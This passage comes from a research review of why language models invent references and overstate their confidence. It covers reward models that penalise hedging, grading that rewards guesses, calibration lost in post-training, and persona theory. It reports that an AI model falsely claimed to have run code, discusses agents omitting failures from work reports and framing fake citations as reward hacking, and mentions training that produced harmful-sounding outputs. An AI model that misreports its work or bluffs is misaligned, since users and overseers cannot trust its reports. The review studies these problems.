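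These rates are much lower than those for models without search, but they cover web addresses, not full references, and nobody ran the same model with search on and off. For four of the OpenAI systems, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy. Real pages go offline too, so if a system had taken all its addresses from search results, a few of the dead ones should have had archived copies. Some of these systems may have written addresses from memory even though they could search.

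Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models, including GPT-5.1, a tool for checking web addresses. On the same questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 5–16% to less than 1%. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a more thorough solution in academic search tools, where the software takes the authors' names and the title from a database instead of having the model write them. Such a tool can still misreport a paper's findings, which is the error people make most often.

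### Base models and assistants

If models learned to invent references from people, base models should invent them before any post-training. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared three base models with nine later versions from different stages of post-training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished assistants. Most of the increase came in the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers.

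Asking for at least two citations lowered the share from 9% to 1% in base models but raised it from 34% to 74% in post-trained ones.

This is weaker evidence for the incentive explanation than it looks, because the base models mostly didn't give references at all. Only 5% to 21% of their answers contained one, compared with 76% to 84% for the finished assistants, and Naboulsi counted an answer without references as free of invention. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved much more like an assistant. Its share rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. If Qwen really had no post-training, then pretraining alone can teach a model to invent references, and post-training mainly makes models give references more often.

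Naboulsi also found that when the models were told in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with references fell from 68% to 32%.

### Whether models can tell which references they invented

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal and colleagues asked models whether a paper existed and also asked them several times who had written it. The answers about authorship tended to agree for real papers and vary for invented ones. Those models are long out of date, but Naser found a similar pattern in newer ones. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real 89% of the time, compared with 29% for those it gave only once. References that three or more models gave were real 96% of the time.

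One would expect this if a model draws invented titles from a wide range of possibilities. The model doesn't need to recognise which titles it invented, because the person comparing its answers does that.

Naboulsi trained a probe on the internal activity of one model, Tülu 3 8B, as it processed references. Given one invented and one real reference from questions outside its training data, the probe ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on references.

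However, the probe may only have learned what invented references look like. Naser built a classifier that used only features of each reference's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the title, and it ranked pairs correctly 88% of the time. Invented references had fewer authors on average and rarely included "et al." The two studies used different references, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A better test would run both classifiers on the same references and check whether the internal activity improved the ranking.

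Some newer models do decline requests for references. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 15%, with replies that they couldn't supply reliable details. None of the other 24 models declined more than 3%. But 21% of the references Opus 4.8 did give were invented, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. If Opus 4.8 had mainly declined the requests it couldn't answer correctly, a much smaller share of its remaining references should have been invented. It may have become more likely to decline without becoming much better at detecting when it would invent a reference.

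### Invented references in later corpora

Many invented references have now reached the scientific literature. Topaz told 林 that an AI tool had inserted one into his commentary while he was using it to polish the text. He had checked the references himself, but it was a journal editor who caught the error. His audit found that the rate of invented references in biomedical papers rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

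Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four collections of papers. Some references failed to match any known work even before ChatGPT, often because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. These are their estimates for August 2025:

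| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued for the rest of 2025, the year's total would be about 147,000. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and peer review removed few of them. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, 85% of their invented references were still there.

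The estimate for PubMed Central is more than twenty times the rate in Topaz's audit, which covered papers from the same archive. The audit presumably counted only references individually identified as invented, so it probably missed many. But even if its figure for 2023 were too low by the same factor, only about one reference in 5,000 would have been invented, which is far below the models' rates.

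Nobody seems to have made a similar count for ordinary web pages, which make up most of a typical corpus.

A later model that trains on these papers probably won't memorise many of the invented references. Models tend to invent a different reference each time, so most will appear only once or twice, and Niimi's results suggest that this is too few for a model to reproduce them. The exceptions are invented references that people copy from one another. Tay mentions a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Elsevier's sample has more than 500, which is well within the range where GPT-4.1 began to get details right.

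The effect on the general habit of inventing references is harder to predict. An invented reference has the same form as a real one, so a few more in the corpus shouldn't teach a model anything new about how to write references. But they make it harder to test whether models learned to bluff by copying people, because a newer corpus also contains bluffs by earlier models.

Search may be the bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of nonexistent works have entries in Google Scholar because papers had cited them. A person or a model that looks up one of these references may take the entry as evidence that the work is real. Developers could filter invented references out of a corpus by checking each one against a database, but that would become less reliable as databases add more entries for invented works.

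## What training after pretraining adds

People answering questions on Stack Exchange used common hedges four times as often as common boosters. A model that copied them would also use more hedges than boosters, as base models do. Kaitlyn Zhou, who led the Stack Exchange counts, later led a study to find the stage of training at which this pattern reverses.

### Hedges before and after human feedback

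In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one that OpenAI had fine-tuned on example answers, and one that had also been through reinforcement learning on human ratings. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions with instructions such as "Please answer the question and provide your certainty level". The first two versions produced more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the third did the reverse. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions, but the chat versions had been through both kinds of post-training, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to reinforcement learning specifically. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

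The same study tested nine finished models of that period, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When not asked about certainty, the models used a hedge or booster in about 5% of their answers. Across the prompts that asked for certainty or step-by-step reasoning, 20% of responses contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with boosters were wrong.

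A model can sound certain without using boosters, which are words that express certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with the start of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time when it used a booster, and about as often when it made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So removing hedges in post-training would be enough to make a model's guesses look like knowledge.

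### What raters and reward models prefer

To find out why the hedges disappear, Zhou and colleagues examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the four collections of comparisons it was trained on. Each comparison pairs a chosen text with a rejected one, and the researchers counted the hedges and boosters in both. They also had the reward model score responses such as "I think it's" to questions about capital cities.

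| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | – | 4.03 |
| Booster | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |

Boosters were slightly more common in the texts the annotators rejected than in those they chose. The annotators disfavoured hedges only a little, choosing hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones in direct comparisons.

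The reward model's scores are much further apart than that. Developers usually train such models so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer text *a* to text *b*:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

By this formula, a gap of 5.89 points between a plain statement and a hedged one means that raters would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. The annotators' actual preference was much weaker. The comparison is rough because fragments like "I think it's" are unlike the full texts the reward model learned from. Still, a reward model can evidently turn a slight preference for plain statements into a heavy penalty for hedging, which reinforcement learning then uses to train the chatbot.

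Another weakness of these counts is that the hedged texts may have been less accurate, since writers and models hedge more when they are wrong. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would then reject hedged texts more often, even without objecting to hedging.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the wording. They tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four reward models at or near the top of a public ranking. Each answer began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged, though a sensible reward model should do the opposite. Hedging only the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

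Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. The preferred label correlated at best weakly (0.00 to 0.35) with whether the reward model could identify the right answer.

The reward models' bias against hedging was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The models then penalised hedges less, and their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They now tended to prefer plain wording on questions where they could pick out the right answer and hedged wording where they couldn't. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so the study doesn't show how much a chatbot's wording would change.

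### Whether a rater's taste is a kind of inheritance

Raters are people too. One could therefore argue that models do inherit overconfidence from humans, but through ratings instead of web text.

This is broadly right, but a rater who prefers "The capital is Canberra" to "I think the capital is Canberra" hasn't overclaimed. The rater is showing a reader's taste for plain answers, which may well be reasonable when the people answering know the subject. It becomes a problem when training applies it to a model that writes "The capital is" whether or not it has the information. The remedy also differs, because removing every bluff from the corpus wouldn't change the ratings, and a developer could correct a reward model without changing the corpus.

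Humans also contribute less to this preference than it first appears. The annotators disliked hedges only slightly, and one of the four collections that Zhou and colleagues examined was synthetic. Some forms of post-training replace ratings with a program that checks whether the model's answer is right. If those forms also make models overconfident, human taste can't be the whole cause.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

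On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" and deducts nothing for wrong answers, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points per question by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Over a hundred such questions, guessing earns about ten points and produces about ninety false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing scores better on average however small the chance of being right, so the best strategy on such a test is to always answer.

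Taking points off for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot k$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

An examiner who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above *t* can therefore set $k = t/(1-t)$, which makes the threshold *t*.

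| Confidence threshold | Points lost for an error | Expected score from a 10% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but by their own formula it should be 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

Several Indian entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Tests of language models mostly don't. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing tests, so that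 a model could follow the single rule of answering when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold.

The argument describes the best strategy for a test, but a test changes a model only if developers train it on similar scoring or choose between versions by their scores. Right-or-wrong grading can teach a model to answer when it should decline, but it does little to teach the model to drop "I think", because a grader who checks only whether the answer is right will usually give "Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" the same mark. The reward models' bias against hedges is a better explanation for missing hedges.

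### How rewards distort a model's probabilities

Right-or-wrong rewards can also make a model's internal probabilities match its accuracy less closely. For example, a well-calibrated base model might give three plausible answers to a question, A, B and C, probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If it samples answers in those proportions, it will be right 34.5% of the time. Pretraining penalizes moving away from these probabilities because they match how often each answer is right.

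If reinforcement learning instead gives one point for each correct answer, the model scores highest by always answering A. This raises its accuracy to 40%, but its internal probability for A rises towards 100%. The model becomes overconfident by nearly 60 percentage points, even with no overconfident text in its training data. Real training normally stops well short of this extreme, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

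Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this difference on free-form answers, which are harder to check than multiple-choice ones because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 meant Paris, the confidence was 70%.

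More than 650 experiments tested open models from several families on trivia and mathematics. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not well calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

The researchers also tested one Mistral model after fine-tuning on example answers, and again after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base and fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this because DPO, unlike fine-tuning on examples, doesn't use the same penalty as pretraining. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could reduce the pretraining penalty by lowering its confidence,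 so training with that penalty should remove such errors if they are easy for the model to correct.

Base models still bluff, since a model that gives "Paris" a well-calibrated 20% probability can answer "It's Paris" without hedging. Post-training damages this calibration, which someone with access to the probabilities could have used to catch the bluff.

### Exceptions and disagreements

Base models lose their calibration and become underconfident when they reason at length about mathematics. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, although many of the 50 attempts reached a different one. If 30 of the 50 attempts agree, the model's confidence is 60%, while its accuracy is near 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't predict its answer before working through the problem, so pretraining has no easy way to match its probabilities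 to its accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned at length were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones. Current models often reason before they answer, so the contrast between base models and assistants on short questions may not apply to much of what they do.

Studies also disagree about fine-tuning on example answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training and found that every stage, including this fine-tuning, made its calibration worse. The Mistral and OLMo developers used different example answers, and the two studies measured confidence differently, so both results may be right.

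Tan and colleagues then tried a simple fix: they kept the post-trained model's answers but measured confidence by the probabilities that its base model assigned to them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the expected calibration error on trivia questions from 0.173 to 0.031. On questions that people had typed into Google, the error fell from 0.453 to 0.246, so the base model was also poorly calibrated on those answers.

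A simple linear formula gave almost the same improvement without running the base model each time. It was trained to convert the assistant's internal activity into what the base model's would have been, and using it gave an error of 0.039 on the trivia questions. The assistant evidently still contained most of the information needed for a good estimate, but post-training had changed how it turned that information into probabilities.

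### Errors at near-certainty

If someone checks only a model's low-confidence answers, they would probably catch an error made with 40% confidence but miss one made with 95%. In September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues counted such high-confidence errors in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens (pieces of text). They called an error highly confident if this mean was at least 95%.

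The first two columns of figures below give their counts. The last two give the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | After post-training | Share wrong, base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
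| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Part of that increase occurred because post-trained models are near-certain more often, including when they are right. The share of near-certain answers that are wrong is a fairer measure. A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than about 5% of the answers to which it gives at least 95% confidence. The base models met that standard, but the post-trained models missed it by a wide margin.

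The errors were also stable. When the researchers asked the post-trained models the same questions ten more times, the models repeated the same wrong answer every time for 68% of the near-certain errors. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Stable errors are worse for users, who can catch a random guess by asking again.

Chat formatting explains some of the increase. In a separate comparison of three models, Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models bare questions, without the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The models then gave fewer wrong answers with near certainty, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base models did.

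They also followed a Llama 3.1 model through Tülu 3, a post-training recipe whose developers published each intermediate version of the model. The recipe's final stage is reinforcement learning in which a program marks answers right or wrong.

| Stage | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 258 | 8.0% |
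| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% |
| After right-or-wrong rewards | 852 | 13.5% |

The last row is relevant to the argument about raters because confident errors rose by another 37% in a stage where raters' preferences did not determine the reward. One would expect this if right-or-wrong scoring itself pushes probabilities towards the extremes. But the increase was smaller than those from fine-tuning, which quadrupled the errors, and DPO, which then more than doubled them.

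Comparing published models can't rule out every other difference between them, but Huang and colleagues also continued DPO on an already post-trained Mistral model, making repeated passes over the same preference data. Near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. The text was the same throughout, so the extra training caused the increase in errors.

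The DPO formula explains why this can happen. If Δ is how much further training has moved the model towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one, the penalty for a pair is

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where β is a positive constant. The penalty keeps shrinking as Δ grows and never reaches zero, so the model can always reduce it by becoming more extreme. When Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the gap, the model made 1,559 near-certain errors after eight passes, or 35% fewer. After a single pass the ceiling reduced them by only 2%, so it mainly prevented the damage from excessive training.

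This paper's exact figures deserve caution because some of them conflict. It gives counts of 38 and 63 near-certain errors for the base Llama 3.1 8B, and its results for two sets of questions add up to a third count, 23. Post-training also lowers that model's accuracy in the main comparison but raises it in a more detailed breakdown. The finding that post-training makes models more overconfident is more trustworthy than the reported multiples, because other studies with different methods also find it.

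### Stated confidence and a model's own answers

Most of these comparisons concern internal probabilities, which users don't see. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice exam questions to measure both kinds of confidence in six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

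In the study, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the average calibration error of the models' internal probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat format raised the error further, to 0.22.

The percentages that models stated were poor even before post-training. The researchers asked the model how likely each of the four possible answers was to be correct, one at a time. The average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in chat format. These figures look extreme partly because three of the four answers were always wrong, so a model that said 90% every time would have an error of 0.65.

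After pretraining, a model has fairly good internal probabilities but little ability to report them, and post-training makes both worse. Copying human text could explain why base models state unreliable percentages, since people write some percentages far more often than others. But pretraining also gives a model few examples in which a stated percentage describes the model's own chance of being right, so it might report its chances badly even if every writer were careful.

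Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the post-trained models the same answers in two ways, as part of the user's message and as the model's own earlier reply. The models stated more confidence in answers presented as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". Only one of the four answers to each question can be correct, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the totals averaged about 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's and 198% to 315% for those presented as the model's own.

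GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. A general tendency to agree with users would instead have made the models more confident in the users' answers.

The researchers suggest that a model trusts its own replies because it would normally have given an answer only if it found that answer likely. That is reasonable in ordinary use, but in this test the researchers supplied all the answers, including ones the model would never have chosen. The two versions of the question also differed slightly in wording, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The test needs a chat format, so the researchers didn't run it on base models, and the results show how finished assistants behave but not which stage of training made them that way.

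### Circuits that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence ratings. It studied two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

Zhao and colleagues collected cases where the model's answer was wrong. They then copied each conversation, changing only the wrong answer to the correct one. In some cases the model became much *less* confident when it saw the correct answer. The researchers focused on these cases because comparing the two copies should show what kept confidence in the wrong answer so high.

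They compared the model's internal activity in the two copies and estimated how much each connection between its components contributed to the difference. A small group of connections, which they call a circuit, accounted for most of the difference. The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least about 70% of the effect on their own. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high figures over low ones. Largely the same components mattered for three sets of questions.

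Zhao and colleagues then lowered the models' stated confidence by adjusting the ten most important components. On questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the best setting of one method cut the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. These improvements are large, but they don't show that the models became much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Lowering the stated confidence on every answer would also reduce the error of a model that is usually wrong and nearly always confident.

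Zhao and colleagues examined two models that had already been through post-training, but not their base versions, so their study can't show whether pretraining or post-training created the circuit. They think post-training may have strengthened it. The poor percentages of the base models in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that at least part of the circuit could predate post-training. Researchers could settle this by looking for the same components in the base models and in versions saved after each later stage.

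### Reports of completed work

Current models often work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps and then telling the user what they did. This gives them new ways to overclaim, as when o3 claimed to have run code on a MacBook. Agent tasks, too, are often graded simply as right or wrong. On SWE-bench, one of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, a model gets credit if its change to a program passes a set of automatic checks. It gets no credit for honestly reporting that a missing file made the task impossible, and it loses none for describing a successful change misleadingly.

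If an agent left such an obstacle out of its report, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation, because when an agent has just failed to open a file, that failure is in its context. Rewards that depend only on the result of a task might teach it to omit the failure, and so might training on work reports by people who don't mention what went wrong. Researchers could separate these two causes by comparing the same model's reports before and after it trains on such rewards.

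## How the character a model plays changes its confidence

A model bluffs about Tom Hale's birthday when it lacks the date but writes like someone who knows it. According to the persona explanation, whether it writes that way depends on the character it is playing. If so, changing the character should change how confident the model's answers sound, even when the information it has stays the same.

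### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, set this idea out in detail. They call this theory of language models the persona selection model, and they credit earlier writers with the general idea.

According to the theory, a model has to keep track of what people want and know to predict text about them well. For example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the model has to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pretraining on stories, speeches and forum threads therefore teaches a model to play many different characters.

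Post-training then provides examples of how one character, the Assistant, responds to users. In the strictest version of the theory, each example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a question and $y$ the answer in the example, Bayes' rule gives the probability of that character after training:

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

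Suppose the Assistant could be either of two characters, each with a probability of 50%. One is a careful person who knows the answer to one obscure question in five and admits ignorance about the rest. The other confidently answers every question, whether or not they know the answer. A single training example in which the Assistant confidently answers an obscure question raises the probability of the second character to 83%, and another raises it to 96%. This happens even if both answers are correct, so a developer who only shows the Assistant giving correct answers could still teach the model that the Assistant answers every question.

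Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows how a model could come to play a character who knows more than the model does. They compare a model to the author of a story. If a character says that water boils at 50 °C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. A model that bluffs is more like a novelist who knows little chemistry but has to write dialogue for a brilliant chemist. The chemist would know the answer, so the novelist makes up something that sounds right.

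The persona explanation therefore still depends on the model lacking knowledge, since a novelist who knew the chemistry would have no reason to invent it. But the corpus has a different role in this explanation, as a source of characters for the model to play.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), 22 models rated themselves on 464 traits, and nearly all placed themselves towards the knowledgeable and competent ends of the scales. This is weak evidence about bluffing, because a model may have learned to describe itself this way from its developer. It would be more useful to know whether the models that rate themselves highest also bluff the most.

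### Evidence and rival views

Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from experiments in which training a model on one narrow habit also changed its other behavior. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also output that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Models trained to insert security flaws into code also output text about wanting to harm people, but not when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but with the request it was no longer a sign that its writer was malicious.

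If bluffing works the same way, rewarding a model for confident guesses about one subject should make it bluff about others. The wider drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know may be an example, although it has other possible causes.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without giving it any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. A model could inherit overconfidence in the same way from web pages that describe AI assistants as all-knowing, even if none of those pages contained a bluff for it to copy.

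Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains. The main rival view is that post-training creates new behaviour. Reinforcement learning can do this, since networks trained with it learned to play chess and Go better than any person without ever seeing a human game.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues also shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's lines. They wrote a user's message that assigned a task by coin flip: a dice problem for heads, or working out how to poison a city's water supply for tails. They then let Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence with the result of the flip. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such task pairs, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak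 into other text, but the result also fits the view that the model itself has acquired preferences.

They also describe a middle position, in which post-training leaves the characters mostly unchanged but builds a simple mechanism for choosing between them. If reward models score plain statements above hedged ones, that mechanism could come to select whichever character sounds most confident. The model would have learned the character in pretraining, and the rewards would have trained it to use that character. The persona and incentive explanations would then both be right, and an experiment that only changed the character in the prompt couldn't separate their effects.

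### Experts, laypeople and members of different groups

Xu and colleagues tested how characters affect Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024. They told each model that it was an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and gave it multiple-choice science questions in groups of ten. In a separate prompt, they described someone called A, for example as an expert in physics, and asked how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly.

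They then compared the model's error about the character with its error about itself. If $C$ is the predicted score and $A$ the actual score, their measure is

$$(C_{\text{character}} - A_{\text{character}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

For example, a model might predict 90% accuracy when playing an expert and 70% when answering as itself, then get 60% right both times. It would have overestimated by 30 points as the expert and 10 as itself, so the measure would be the difference, 20 percentage points. By this measure, all three models overestimated experts and underestimated laypeople, while their accuracy stayed about the same whichever character they played.

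The predictions were reasonable, because a real physicist would do better than a layperson. They were wrong because playing either character doesn't change a model's knowledge of physics. Since the question was about A, the experiment shows that the models predict experts will do better, but not that playing an expert raised their confidence in their own answers.

Another test by Xu and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. They told the models "You are a..." followed by a race, a gender and an age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer correctly. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores for every group. Both were less confident when playing women than men or non-binary people, and less confident when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than those in between. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, showed little difference between groups. Accuracy again hardly changed,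 so the character affected the two older models' stated confidence but had little effect on their knowledge.

The results for race are less reliable because the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction describes Asian characters as more confident than others, but its results section reports that Llama was especially underconfident when playing them.

Stated confidence can also change without any change of character. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant text to the prompt raised these ratings. It also weakened their correlation with the models' internal probabilities, which was already slight, averaging 0.135 across individual answers. Telling the models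 to base their ratings on those probabilities brought no significant improvement.

If irrelevant text can raise a model's stated confidence, a difference in confidence between an expert prompt and no prompt may have little to do with expertise. Comparing two characters in otherwise identical prompts is more informative. The confidence gap Xu and colleagues found between female and male characters is therefore better evidence for the persona explanation than a general rise or fall in confidence would be.

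### Whether "you are an expert" makes a model more accurate

Many users begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, 2023) tested personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no improvement over prompts without a persona.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) reports that expert personas could help with questions in their own subject but reduced performance overall. Models also scored highest on exam questions when playing someone with a graduate education, lower with a college education, and lowest with a high-school education. We would expect this if a model resembles an author, who can write a character less knowledgeable than themselves but can't give a character facts they don't have. Xu and colleagues found no such drop for laypeople, perhaps because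 they used different models and roles.

More recent tests found that expert prompts can reduce accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied six fairly small open models. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In an example from another test, Mistral 7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine combinations with a total below 3, when there is only one.

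The same prompts improved the models' manner. Expert personas raised scores for writing and for extracting information from a text. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one test of attempts to bypass safety training from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens habits from post-training, such as tone and format, but interferes with recalling facts from pretraining. They also note that a science persona added no knowledge but produced the structured answers that the judge, another language model, seemed to favor. Such a judge could give a model higher scores for sounding like an expert.

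But for two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, almost any persona, relevant or not, improved scores on reasoning, coding and science, so the extra text probably mattered more than the expertise. The study didn't measure confidence, so it shows only that assigning an expert character doesn't reliably add knowledge.

### Finding a direction for making things up

Researchers can also change the character a model plays by altering the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as a tendency to hallucinate. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

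1. A language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, such as to invent an answer when unsure and to admit ignorance when unsure.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction, while the researchers record its internal activity as a long list of numbers.
3. They average the activity for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other.

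If $\bar h_{+}$ is the average activity for answers that show the trait and $\bar h_{-}$ the average for answers that don't, the persona vector is

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activity $h$ as it generates text, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model invent more, and a negative $\alpha$ less. Marks and colleagues report that adding the vectors produces the traits. Steering adds no new facts to the model, so whether it invents an answer must depend on more than the facts it has learned.

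The same vector can flag training examples that would make a model hallucinate more. For each example, researchers compare the model's activity on the example's answer with its activity on the answer it would have given itself, and measure the difference along $v$:

$$\Delta = \frac{(h_{\text{example}} - h_{\text{own}})\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

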